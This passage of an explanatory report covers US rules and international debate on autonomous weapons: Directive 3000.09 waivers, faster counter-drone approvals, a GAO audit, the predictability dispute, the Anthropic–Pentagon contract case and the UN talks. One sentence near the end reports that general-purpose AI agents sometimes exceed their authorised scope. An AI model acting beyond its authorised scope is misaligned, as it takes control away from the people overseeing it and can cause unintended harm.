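The directive requires a new review if an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those covered by the old approval. This test works reasonably well for hand-written software with a clear list of changes, but it is harder to apply to a learned recogniser. Retraining might alter every weight without changing the recogniser's behaviour much, or a few new pictures might make it mistake buses for launchers. Officials would need test results to know whether a change was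 substantial, so they may have to do much of the review before they can decide whether the rules require one.

In urgent cases, any of the officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive senior review. The directive sets no expiry date for the waiver. Under the 2012 version, a waiver could not remove the legal review that formed part of senior review, but the 2023 version has no such exception. Other provisions still require the services to carry out legal reviews, so a waiver doesn't exempt a weapon from the law. But it may remove a point at which senior officials had to confirm that the legal work was finished.

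*Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, legislative text in the AGORA archive of AI laws and policies, would amend the US Code to require notice of waivers under the directive. Notice would give people outside the approval chain a chance to ask about a bad waiver, though it wouldn't stop one.

The directive doesn't cover mines, cyber capabilities or systems that aren't weapons. The last exclusion could apply to software that recommends targets to a headquarters. CSIS wants the department to treat the whole chain of sensors and targeting software as a weapon system. Under the present rules, an army could put a simple missile through every required test while paying less attention to the software that chose its target.

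### Fewer people in the test office

The director of operational test and evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered this office cut to 46 staff, about half its previous number. He argued in his memorandum that the office had been doing redundant work that the law didn't require.

Under the directive, this office oversees standards for operational tests of autonomous weapons, judges whether the weapons it monitors have met them, approves test plans for major programmes, and decides what data the services must collect after fielding. The 2023 revision increased its discretion. The old text required testing for every new operating state, but the director now decides when that is necessary.

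A smaller office could still do this well if it dropped less important work and other testers took over some of its duties. Staff numbers alone aren't evidence that anyone has skipped a test. But someone still has to find time to examine each new version of a learned system, and armed forces want to update these systems often.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In its revised targeting doctrine, the Pentagon foresees a shift to AI that initiates actions while humans monitor. This wouldn't necessarily conflict with Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A Pentagon official described current practice as stricter, saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The department could abandon that practice without violating the directive.

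According to Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV, the doctrine also warns the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting adds that automation does not replace human thinking or communication. Commanders remain responsible for what they attack. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them.

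Some targeting experts hope that more automation will prevent mistakes. Software could, for instance, compare a proposed target with public maps and prompt a person to look again if the building appears to be a school. Such a check could be useful even if it missed many schools, as long as staff didn't treat the lack of a warning as proof that a target was military. The doctrine's new material on civilian harm came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed an estimated 120 children. It isn't clear whether the revision reflects lessons from that war.

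### NSPM-11 and the missing update

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes it as part of a broader effort to speed up AI development and roll back Biden administration oversight requirements. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as a relatively obscure document that had become central to an argument about military AI.

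No updated text appears to have been made public by early December, three months after the deadline. The department may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it. The 2023 version is therefore the latest that outsiders can read, and the new one may not keep its exemptions or approval process.

The White House memorandum requires the updated directive to respect the chain of command and fit a policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid use of AI. It also requires the department to review the directive every year. Annual review would suit a fast-moving technology, as long as the training and test plans that depend on the directive can keep up with any changes.

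As well as addressing speed, the memorandum orders security and functionality measures that include testing, and it gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. It also calls for an AI test range if money is available. Good common methods could make reviews faster and better, because testers wouldn't have to invent a procedure for every weapon. But some of the guidance will be classified, so outsiders may never learn how demanding it is.

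### Treating delay as a risk

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum telling officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone weapons as operational risks. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memorandum targets slow safety reviews and delays in getting permission to use radio frequencies.

*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a department press release published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, says lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information. If an official hasn't acted on a request after 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and for the same use unless a material change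 creates a new risk.

Officials should also issue interim or conditional approvals if tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Operators can then use a system before the longer-term paperwork is complete, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An official who refuses a request must send a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against drones.

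A corrected copy followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026) writes in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The corrected copy removed references to a government lawyer assigned to uncrewed systems, who would have helped coordinate fielding reviews. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

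Many counter-drone weapons aren't autonomous, and the memorandum doesn't change the rules for operating them. But it matters a good deal for those that are autonomous, because Hegseth wants to shorten the ordinary safety and legal reviews. Automatic jammers and supervised guns that defend bases are usually exempt from senior review, so these ordinary reviews are among the main checks on them.

Reusing another service's safety review makes sense if the new site resembles the old one. A gun that worked safely on a desert range may be much more dangerous beside a civilian airport, even if its configuration and official purpose are the same. The memorandum's exception for a "material change" should cover this, but someone has to notice the difference and be willing to delay the weapon.

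### A new command for autonomous warfare

*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes Hegseth's order creating a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems, who reports directly to the top of the department. A four-star officer is to lead the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced in September.

The planners of the Autonomous Warfare Command want it to have an initial capability by 1 October 2027 and intend to nominate a commander by 7 January. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's mission, which includes building cheap uncrewed weapons rapidly and "winning the cost exchange". The planners also want Congress to give the command powers to buy equipment and act somewhat like a military service. This may be difficult because support for the plan in Congress is doubtful, according to Defense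 Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. However, the planners note in their memorandum that Hegseth can delegate some existing powers without new legislation.

A single command could improve safety. If one unit's drones kept mistaking lorries for launchers, the command could warn every other unit and pay for a fix. But it could also spread a faulty recogniser through the whole force more quickly. Directive 3000.09 applies to every part of the department, so under the 2023 text the command would still need outside approval for weapons that aren't exempt.

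### What the 2026 audit found

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon was carrying out its guidance on responsible AI and published the results in its report *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026. The audit covered AI across the department, so it is only partly about autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020 and set out six broader tenets in 2021, including real-time monitoring and department-wide oversight. In 2022 it turned these into a plan with 64 efforts. The chief digital and artificial intelligence officer oversees the work, but each service or agency carries out its own part. The officer's duties under Directive 3000.09 include issuing guidance on testing AI in weapons and helping to turn the ethical principles into testable requirements.

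Four years later, 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten positions. Its working council, where different parts of the department discuss problems, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed the gap on other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told auditors that more collaboration could have helped with problems they had during that time.

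GAO also surveyed officials about ten projects selected from the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February. The ten covered several kinds of AI, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that most respondents had taken at least initial steps to set up oversight and apply the tenets.

Some of the individual answers were less reassuring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives these results from the ten officials:

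- Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the responsible-AI tenets.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The first result isn't necessarily bad, because a team that looks hard for risks should expect to find some. The others are more worrying, although some projects were at an early stage and the tenets are only guidance. If nobody has planned to monitor a target recogniser, the army may not notice when snow or a new type of lorry makes its test results out of date.

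Ten answers are too few to show how common these problems are. Even if GAO had chosen the projects at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The officials were also describing their own projects, so they may have been too generous or not have known what colleagues had planned.

GAO recommended a formal charter for the working council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but hadn't carried them out by 22 October. Officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the office was being reorganised. In August 2025 the department had moved the chief AI officer, who used to report to the deputy secretary, under the research chief. The research chief's office also has a say in approving autonomous weapons, so the move could bring responsible AI and weapons approval closer together,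 but it puts responsible AI one level further from the top of the department.

### Rules in other countries

Britain's main rulebook for military AI is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It puts into practice five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm. The principle of understanding requires that relevant people have an appropriate grasp of an AI system and its outputs, and that designers plan for this. British policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

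The British publication covers military AI of all kinds, including software that isn't part of a weapon, whereas the American Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons whether or not they use AI. An army needs rules for both a hand-programmed missile that searches for radars, which clearly falls under the American rules, and a learned program that recommends targets to a headquarters, which fits more naturally under the British ones.

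Each part of the UK Ministry of Defence has a senior officer for responsible AI. In October 2025 these officers reported their progress since 2024 in the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Publishing such a report is good practice, but it is the ministry's account of its own work. Auditors from outside the department carried out the American audit, and they asked about specific projects, including some where the answers were embarrassing.

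NATO adopted six principles for AI in 2021, including lawfulness, reliability, governability, and explainability and traceability. Explainability and traceability means that AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent. Governability includes being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in an unintended way. The principles help allies discuss the same goals, but they contain no error rates or approval procedure, and each country decides how to apply them to its own weapons.

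China has published diplomatic papers on military AI, including one in 2021 that called for keeping weapons under human control. These papers state positions but don't describe who in the Chinese military approves a weapon or what tests it must pass. Israel has said that people examine and approve targets that its software helps to find, but it seems to have no public counterpart to Directive 3000.09. Both countries may have detailed internal rules, but outsiders can't compare them with American ones. The lack of published rules isn't evidence that the internal rules are strict or that they don't exist.

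### The case for and against faster approval

Hegseth argued for speed in January 2026, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This argument is easy to understand for counter-drone weapons, because uncrewed aircraft have repeatedly flown over American bases without permission, and a gun kept in storage until it is approved cannot protect those bases. Some delays also add no safety, such as when two services review the same system for the same use.

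Interim approvals can be sensible. For example, a base could use a new gun with an operator approving each shot while testers continue to examine its automatic mode. This would give the base some protection and the testers data from real conditions.

One good reply is that much of the delay comes from having too few reviewers. GAO argues that better staffing for responsible AI would help the Pentagon adopt AI faster, because troops are more willing to use systems they have reason to trust. If a department cuts testers and shortens deadlines at the same time, the remaining staff can meet the deadlines by checking less carefully. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI and operationally effective AI should be considered the same thing. That is probably too strong, since a safeguard can protect civilians while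 making a weapon slower. But he is right that a weapon may not be very effective if its users don't understand it.

Some AI suppliers also think AI isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. That is partly why Anthropic, an American company whose tools the Pentagon uses on classified networks, fell out with the department. A supplier knows its own models well but may know less than the military about a particular mission.

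The two sides need to compare estimates such as how many attacks a new weapon would have stopped while it was under review. In an invented example, a base expects one drone attack every two years, and a new gun would stop half of them. During a full review lasting six months, the base can expect 0.25 attacks on average, of which the gun would have stopped 0.125.

There is also a 10% chance that the gun has a fault that would cause two unintended engagements before anyone corrected it. The full review would always find this fault, while a one-month review would find it half the time.

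| Review | Attacks the gun would have stopped | Unintended engagements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One month | 0.021 | 0.1 | 0.121 |
| Six months | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

If the two kinds of loss are equally bad, the short and full reviews are almost equally good, and both are clearly better than none. If shooting down a friendly helicopter is worse than letting one small drone through, the full review is best. If attacks are ten times as frequent, the totals are 0.2 with no review, about 0.31 with the short one and 1.25 with the full one, so fielding the gun at once is best. The result also depends on how much a reviewer can find in a month, which can't be determined by setting a deadline.

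The counter-drone memorandum requires officials who delay or refuse a weapon to record the losses that could result. Public accounts of the memorandum don't describe a similar requirement for officials who approve a weapon to record the chance of an unintended engagement. This biases officials toward approval, because they must sign an explanation immediately if they refuse but may be hard to identify years later if they approve too readily. The Pentagon could keep its deadlines and remove much of this bias by asking for a short written estimate of both risks in every case.

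### From written rules to practice

The public record is incomplete. The latest public targeting doctrine dates from 2018, and the April 2026 version became known only because reporters saw it. No public list shows which autonomous weapons have gone through senior review, which ones officials rejected, or how many received waivers. Even a complete list would be hard to interpret, because an absence of rejections might mean that the services submitted only good designs, that they fixed the problems reviewers raised, or that reviewers approved everything.

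Following the rules doesn't guarantee a safe outcome either, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado complied with its rules of engagement.

To find out whether safeguards work, auditors would need records of what people did with them. Exercise logs could show how often crews fired at simulated friendly aircraft under "weapons tight", and how long they took to obey "hold fire". Maintenance records could show whether anyone had disabled a warning that interrupted them too often. The Pentagon could let cleared auditors study such records without publishing the weaknesses of any particular weapon. Since the three officials didn't know whether their projects would have continuous monitoring, a simple first step would be to ask who will look at the data and what result would make them take the weapon out of service.

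## The dispute over how predictable a weapon must be

The Pentagon's rules require "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will behave as intended, but neither they nor the law of war sets a figure for it. The law of war does require attackers to foresee the effects of their attacks, and governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about how much foresight is enough.

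### What the law requires people to foresee

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, so a commander who launches a searching munition needs a fair idea of what it will attack. Salmanowitz explains that the principle also makes a weapon inherently unlawful if nobody can direct it at a lawful target or if its effects are uncontrollable. Even a crude autonomous weapon can usually pass that test, because it may have some lawful use, such as attacking warships in waters with no civilian ships. Most of the dispute is therefore about particular uses.

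Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Suppose a munition searching for a missile launcher might hit a bus instead and kill the 30 people on board. The expected loss is 0.03 lives if the chance of this is 0.1%, and six if it is 20%. The law doesn't require this calculation, but a commander who can't tell which figure is closer to the truth can hardly judge whether the harm would be excessive.

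Precautions are the steps an attacker must take, where feasible, to protect civilians. They include checking the target, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If jamming will cut the link to a munition, the commander has to take most of these steps before launch.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires countries to review any new weapon they develop or buy to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Reviewers have to predict how armed forces will normally use the weapon and what it will do when used that way.

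None of these duties sets a numerical threshold. Whether harm is "excessive" or a precaution "feasible" depends on the circumstances, so an error rate that is acceptable in a desert may be unacceptable in a town. Some scholars suggest that operators could program a limit on civilian harm for each kind of target, since commanders already use systematic methods to estimate such harm. But a limit set in advance wouldn't reflect later changes in a target's military value, such as when the enemy abandons a launcher and the advantage of destroying it disappears within minutes.

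The duty to comply rests with humans, as Unal and Richard (2024) emphasise in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, and a commander can't escape it by blaming the weapon.

### The case for a ban on unforeseeable effects

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Its reasoning starts from the problem that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. That person must make a legal judgment about the attack before those details are settled.

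The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that banning effects that users can't anticipate and limit, and requiring predictability and explainability, would put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

The ICRC also wants two limits that would reduce how much a user has to foresee. It would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, whose military status doesn't change. A civilian bus is a lawful target only while troops are using it, and it may be full of civilians by the time the weapon arrives. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a person can surrender or be wounded at any moment. It says it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons wouldn't pose a significant risk of violations.

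The campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the rule on weapon reviews, puts more weight on understanding. In *Predictability & understanding technology*, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) want users to understand a weapon well enough before using it to give "a meaningful explanation" of the external conditions that will make it apply force, though they don't expect users to read code. They borrow the idea from European data-protection law, which they describe as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them.

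Moyes gives the example of a weapon that has learned to recognise tanks in a way its developers can't describe. The user can say in advance only that "it will attack things that look like tanks", and can't say what else the software might classify as a tank. This is a serious objection, because laboratory work has found that a recogniser can label most vehicles from the surrounding ground alone. Moyes would also rule out weapons that change their target profiles after launch, since nobody could describe those profiles beforehand.

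Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues that a legal requirement would prohibit some kinds of system, give weapon reviewers something specific to examine, and make it easier to hold users responsible for the systems still allowed. Moyes worries that without such a requirement, armed forces could make someone formally accountable for a system that person never understood.

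Explicability alone wouldn't be enough. The Patriot software that mislabelled the British Tornado used written criteria that an engineer could have explained. The group could fairly reply that the written criteria at least made it possible to discover the danger in advance. A strict version of the group's rule would also exclude many camera-based recognisers, even if they made very few mistakes.

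### Why some governments think existing law is enough

In September 2026 Russia told a UN meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said that the law of war already applies in full, that human control helps ensure compliance, and that each country should decide what form that control takes. Turkey took a similar position, saying that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards", according to another United Nations transcript. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules.

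The best argument for this position is that the existing duties apply whatever the technology. A commander may not use any weapon whose effects they can't foresee well enough to judge proportionality. Testing, legal review and human judgment then determine how predictable the weapon must be in each case. A treaty that banned "unexplainable" weapons would also rely on a word that officials and researchers use in several ways, and it might prohibit an accurate weapon while permitting a simple, inaccurate one.

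The weakness is that each government decides for itself whether its weapons are predictable enough. One country's reviewers might accept a munition after a hundredth of the trials that another country's reviewers required, and both could claim to follow the same law. Secrecy usually prevents anyone from comparing their reasons. Austria warned at the same September meeting that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law.

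### Machines and frightened soldiers

Some writers go further and argue that autonomous weapons could reduce unlawful killing. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot needn't fear for its life, feel anger over a dead comrade, or discard evidence that contradicts what it expects. He claims only that robots could behave better than soldiers, not that they would be perfect. The Vincennes incident supports part of his argument, since the stressed crew reported that the aircraft was diving while the ship's computers correctly recorded it climbing. Russia, too, told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harmful effects.

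Fear lowers the firing threshold described earlier. A soldier who expects to die if he wrongly holds fire may consider that mistake as bad as killing a civilian, so he will fire on weaker evidence. An inexpensive drone can wait for better evidence if holding fire puts only the drone at risk.

But a remotely piloted drone has the same advantage, because its pilot is also out of danger. The argument therefore supports removing soldiers from the battlefield more strongly than it supports removing their judgment. It also doesn't apply to a missile battery, where holding fire may endanger everyone the battery protects. The case for autonomy over remote control is stronger when operators are tired, when there is too little time for them to decide, or when jamming has cut the link.

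### Human performance or an absolute limit

Suppose human crews attack the wrong object in 2% of engagements and an autonomous weapon does so in 1%. An absolute limit of 0.1% would be hard to defend to the people the crews hit by mistake, because it would exclude the weapon and keep the crews, who make mistakes twice as often.

Comparing error rates can also mislead. If the crews carry out 1,000 engagements, they make 20 mistakes on average. If the weapon is so cheap and fast that the army carries out 5,000, it makes 50, even though its error rate is lower. The comparison also depends on which crew is chosen. An exhausted crew might err in 4% of engagements and a rested one in 1%, and an army that could change its shifts shouldn't be able to justify a new weapon by comparing it with the exhausted crew. A rested crew with better displays might do better than either the weapon or the exhausted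 crew.

The comparison is also expensive to make. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation is

trials in each group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If the rates are 2% and 1%, testers need about 2,300 independent trials each for the crews and the weapon. The crews would know that no real missile was coming, so they would probably feel much less of the fear that Arkin wants to remove. Accident investigations can't make up for this, because nobody knows how often crews correctly hold their fire.

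Existing law contains both absolute and comparative standards. The ban on indiscriminate attacks is absolute, and an army can't excuse breaking it by showing that its soldiers would have done worse. The duty to choose weapons that reduce civilian harm requires comparing a weapon with every feasible alternative, including waiting. Human performance can therefore help a commander choose between two lawful weapons, but it can't make a weapon lawful. If a weapon performs better than an army's crews, the army has a good reason to use it, as long as the weapon meets the absolute limit in the conditions at hand.

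### Whether reliability can replace understanding

Commanders have long relied on weapons whose individual shots they can't predict. An artillery officer doesn't know exactly where the next shell will land, but knows from testing how widely shells scatter and can use that to decide how far civilians need to be from the target. Someone who accepts this for shells could reasonably ask why a target recogniser with a well-measured error rate should be treated differently.

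A recogniser's mistakes may cluster on one kind of object, and an average error rate doesn't show this. Suppose a recogniser labels 1,000 test vehicles and wrongly flags ten, an error rate of 1%. If the mistakes are spread evenly, a commander who sends the weapon over a road with five school buses should expect it to flag 0.05 buses on average. If the ten mistakes were the only ten school buses in the test, it may well flag all five.

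The commander in this example doesn't need to know how the network processed each picture, because test results broken down by type of vehicle would reveal the problem. But those results can't show how the weapon will treat an ambulance if the test included none, and the kind of understanding Moyes wants would help most in such cases. Wood, who opposes relying on explanations in combat, also wants operators to know their systems well, through long experience. So the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Measured reliability can replace an explanation of a single decision as long as people know which conditions the measurements cover and can keep the weapon within them.

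That answer is less satisfactory after an attack. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues warn in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that opaque systems may sometimes make it harder to investigate alleged violations. An investigator who finds a burnt ambulance wants to know why this weapon attacked this vehicle, and she can't learn that from an error rate.

Human explanations aren't always reliable either, as the Vincennes crew's testimony showed. But investigators can question people, compare their answers with recordings, and punish those who were reckless. If a weapon is opaque, they can still examine the decisions to approve and launch it, provided someone kept the test results and records of the limits the commander set. The accountability argument therefore supports keeping good records at least as strongly as using explainable models.

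### Evidence that could change minds

Researchers could test the practical part of Article 36's case by giving one group of officers a weapon's error rates for each condition, and another group the same figures plus an explanation of what triggers the weapon. Both groups would then predict which objects the weapon would attack in exercises they hadn't seen. If the explanations didn't improve the predictions, Article 36 would have to rest its case mainly on accountability. If the explanations helped most with unfamiliar objects, governments would find it harder to treat testing as a substitute for explanation.

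The ICRC might also need to narrow its demand for understanding if opaque recognisers kept their measured error rates through new seasons, new theatres and attempts at deception. Laboratory evidence so far suggests that they would not. The ICRC's objection to weapons that target people would be harder to change, because it rests partly on the difficulty of recognising surrender and the danger that criminals will acquire such weapons.

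Arkin's side of the dispute would be weakened by trials in which machines do better than crews on familiar targets but much worse on unfamiliar ones. The strongest evidence against relying on national reviews, as some governments do, would be two competent review teams reaching opposite conclusions about the same weapon from the same data. Allies could run that test in secret and publish only how often the teams agreed. Some opposition to new rules probably comes from a wish to keep military options open, which experiments are unlikely to change.

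### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a contract dispute brought the same disagreement to the American courts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

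*Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), from the opinion site PJ Media, reports that Anthropic argued today's most advanced AI models aren't reliable enough to select and engage targets without human involvement. The Pentagon argued that the company's restrictions made Claude unreliable in another way, because commanders couldn't be certain it would perform a lawful task when needed. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Hegseth had the department designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued in two courts over separate designations.

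Anthropic won in California on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", not because it had reason to think the company would sabotage its model. The quotation appears in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, on the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a different and broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had good reason to fear that an important weapon or defence relying on Claude would "fail to engage" when commanders expected it to, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The judges relied partly on evidence that built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude from performing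 tasks government users requested. They rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had retaliated against it for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

Hegseth welcomed the ruling with the words "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. The ruling left the designation under procurement law in force but didn't overturn Lin's decision on the other designation.

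Both sides wanted predictability, but Anthropic feared that a model would attack something it shouldn't, while the Pentagon feared that a model would refuse to act when it should. Reducing one kind of failure often increases the other. The appeals court decided whether the Pentagon could exclude a supplier over the risk of refusal, not whether Claude or any similar model is reliable enough to choose targets. The Pentagon's formula of "all lawful uses" doesn't settle that question either, because whether a use is lawful depends partly on how well the commander can foresee what the model will do.

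Neither side appears to have published trials of Claude selecting targets. Anthropic's caution is consistent with developers' findings that general-purpose agents sometimes exceed their authorised scope, but the company was describing its own product in a contract dispute. Realistic trials that counted wrongful attacks and wrongful refusals separately would be much better evidence than either side's statements.

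### What the UN talks produced

Countries negotiate over autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its group of governmental experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Every country had to consent to the text, so a few could block wording that most supported.

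The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, a draft from December 2025, prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. It told countries to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission through learning during use. It also called for tests so that people would understand a weapon's capabilities and limits. But it didn't mention explainability, and it approached predictability more through the effects of an attack than through the properties of the software.

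By July 2026 the draft also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate, according to the ICRC, which urged countries to keep these requirements. The experts adopted their final report during the night of 4 September, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it mentions none of the four. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames changes demanded by countries including Russia and the United States. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility on human judgment, among other things.

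The final text still affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that can't comply. The group's chairman, Robert in den Bosch, also described a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The text keeps a duty to understand effects but drops the explicit demands on the system itself. This is a real loss for the ICRC and Article 36, because a reviewer can test a requirement for reliability more directly than a general duty to understand. The text was never binding, so the loss is smaller than losing a binding rule would have been.

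By September, a record 76 countries, including 70 of the convention's parties, wanted to start negotiating binding rules. In October, 163 countries backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. But the convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November, again needed consensus. Its president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead.

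The experts now have two years to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Countries that field autonomous weapons in the meantime remain bound by existing law, and each will keep deciding for itself how much foresight that law requires.
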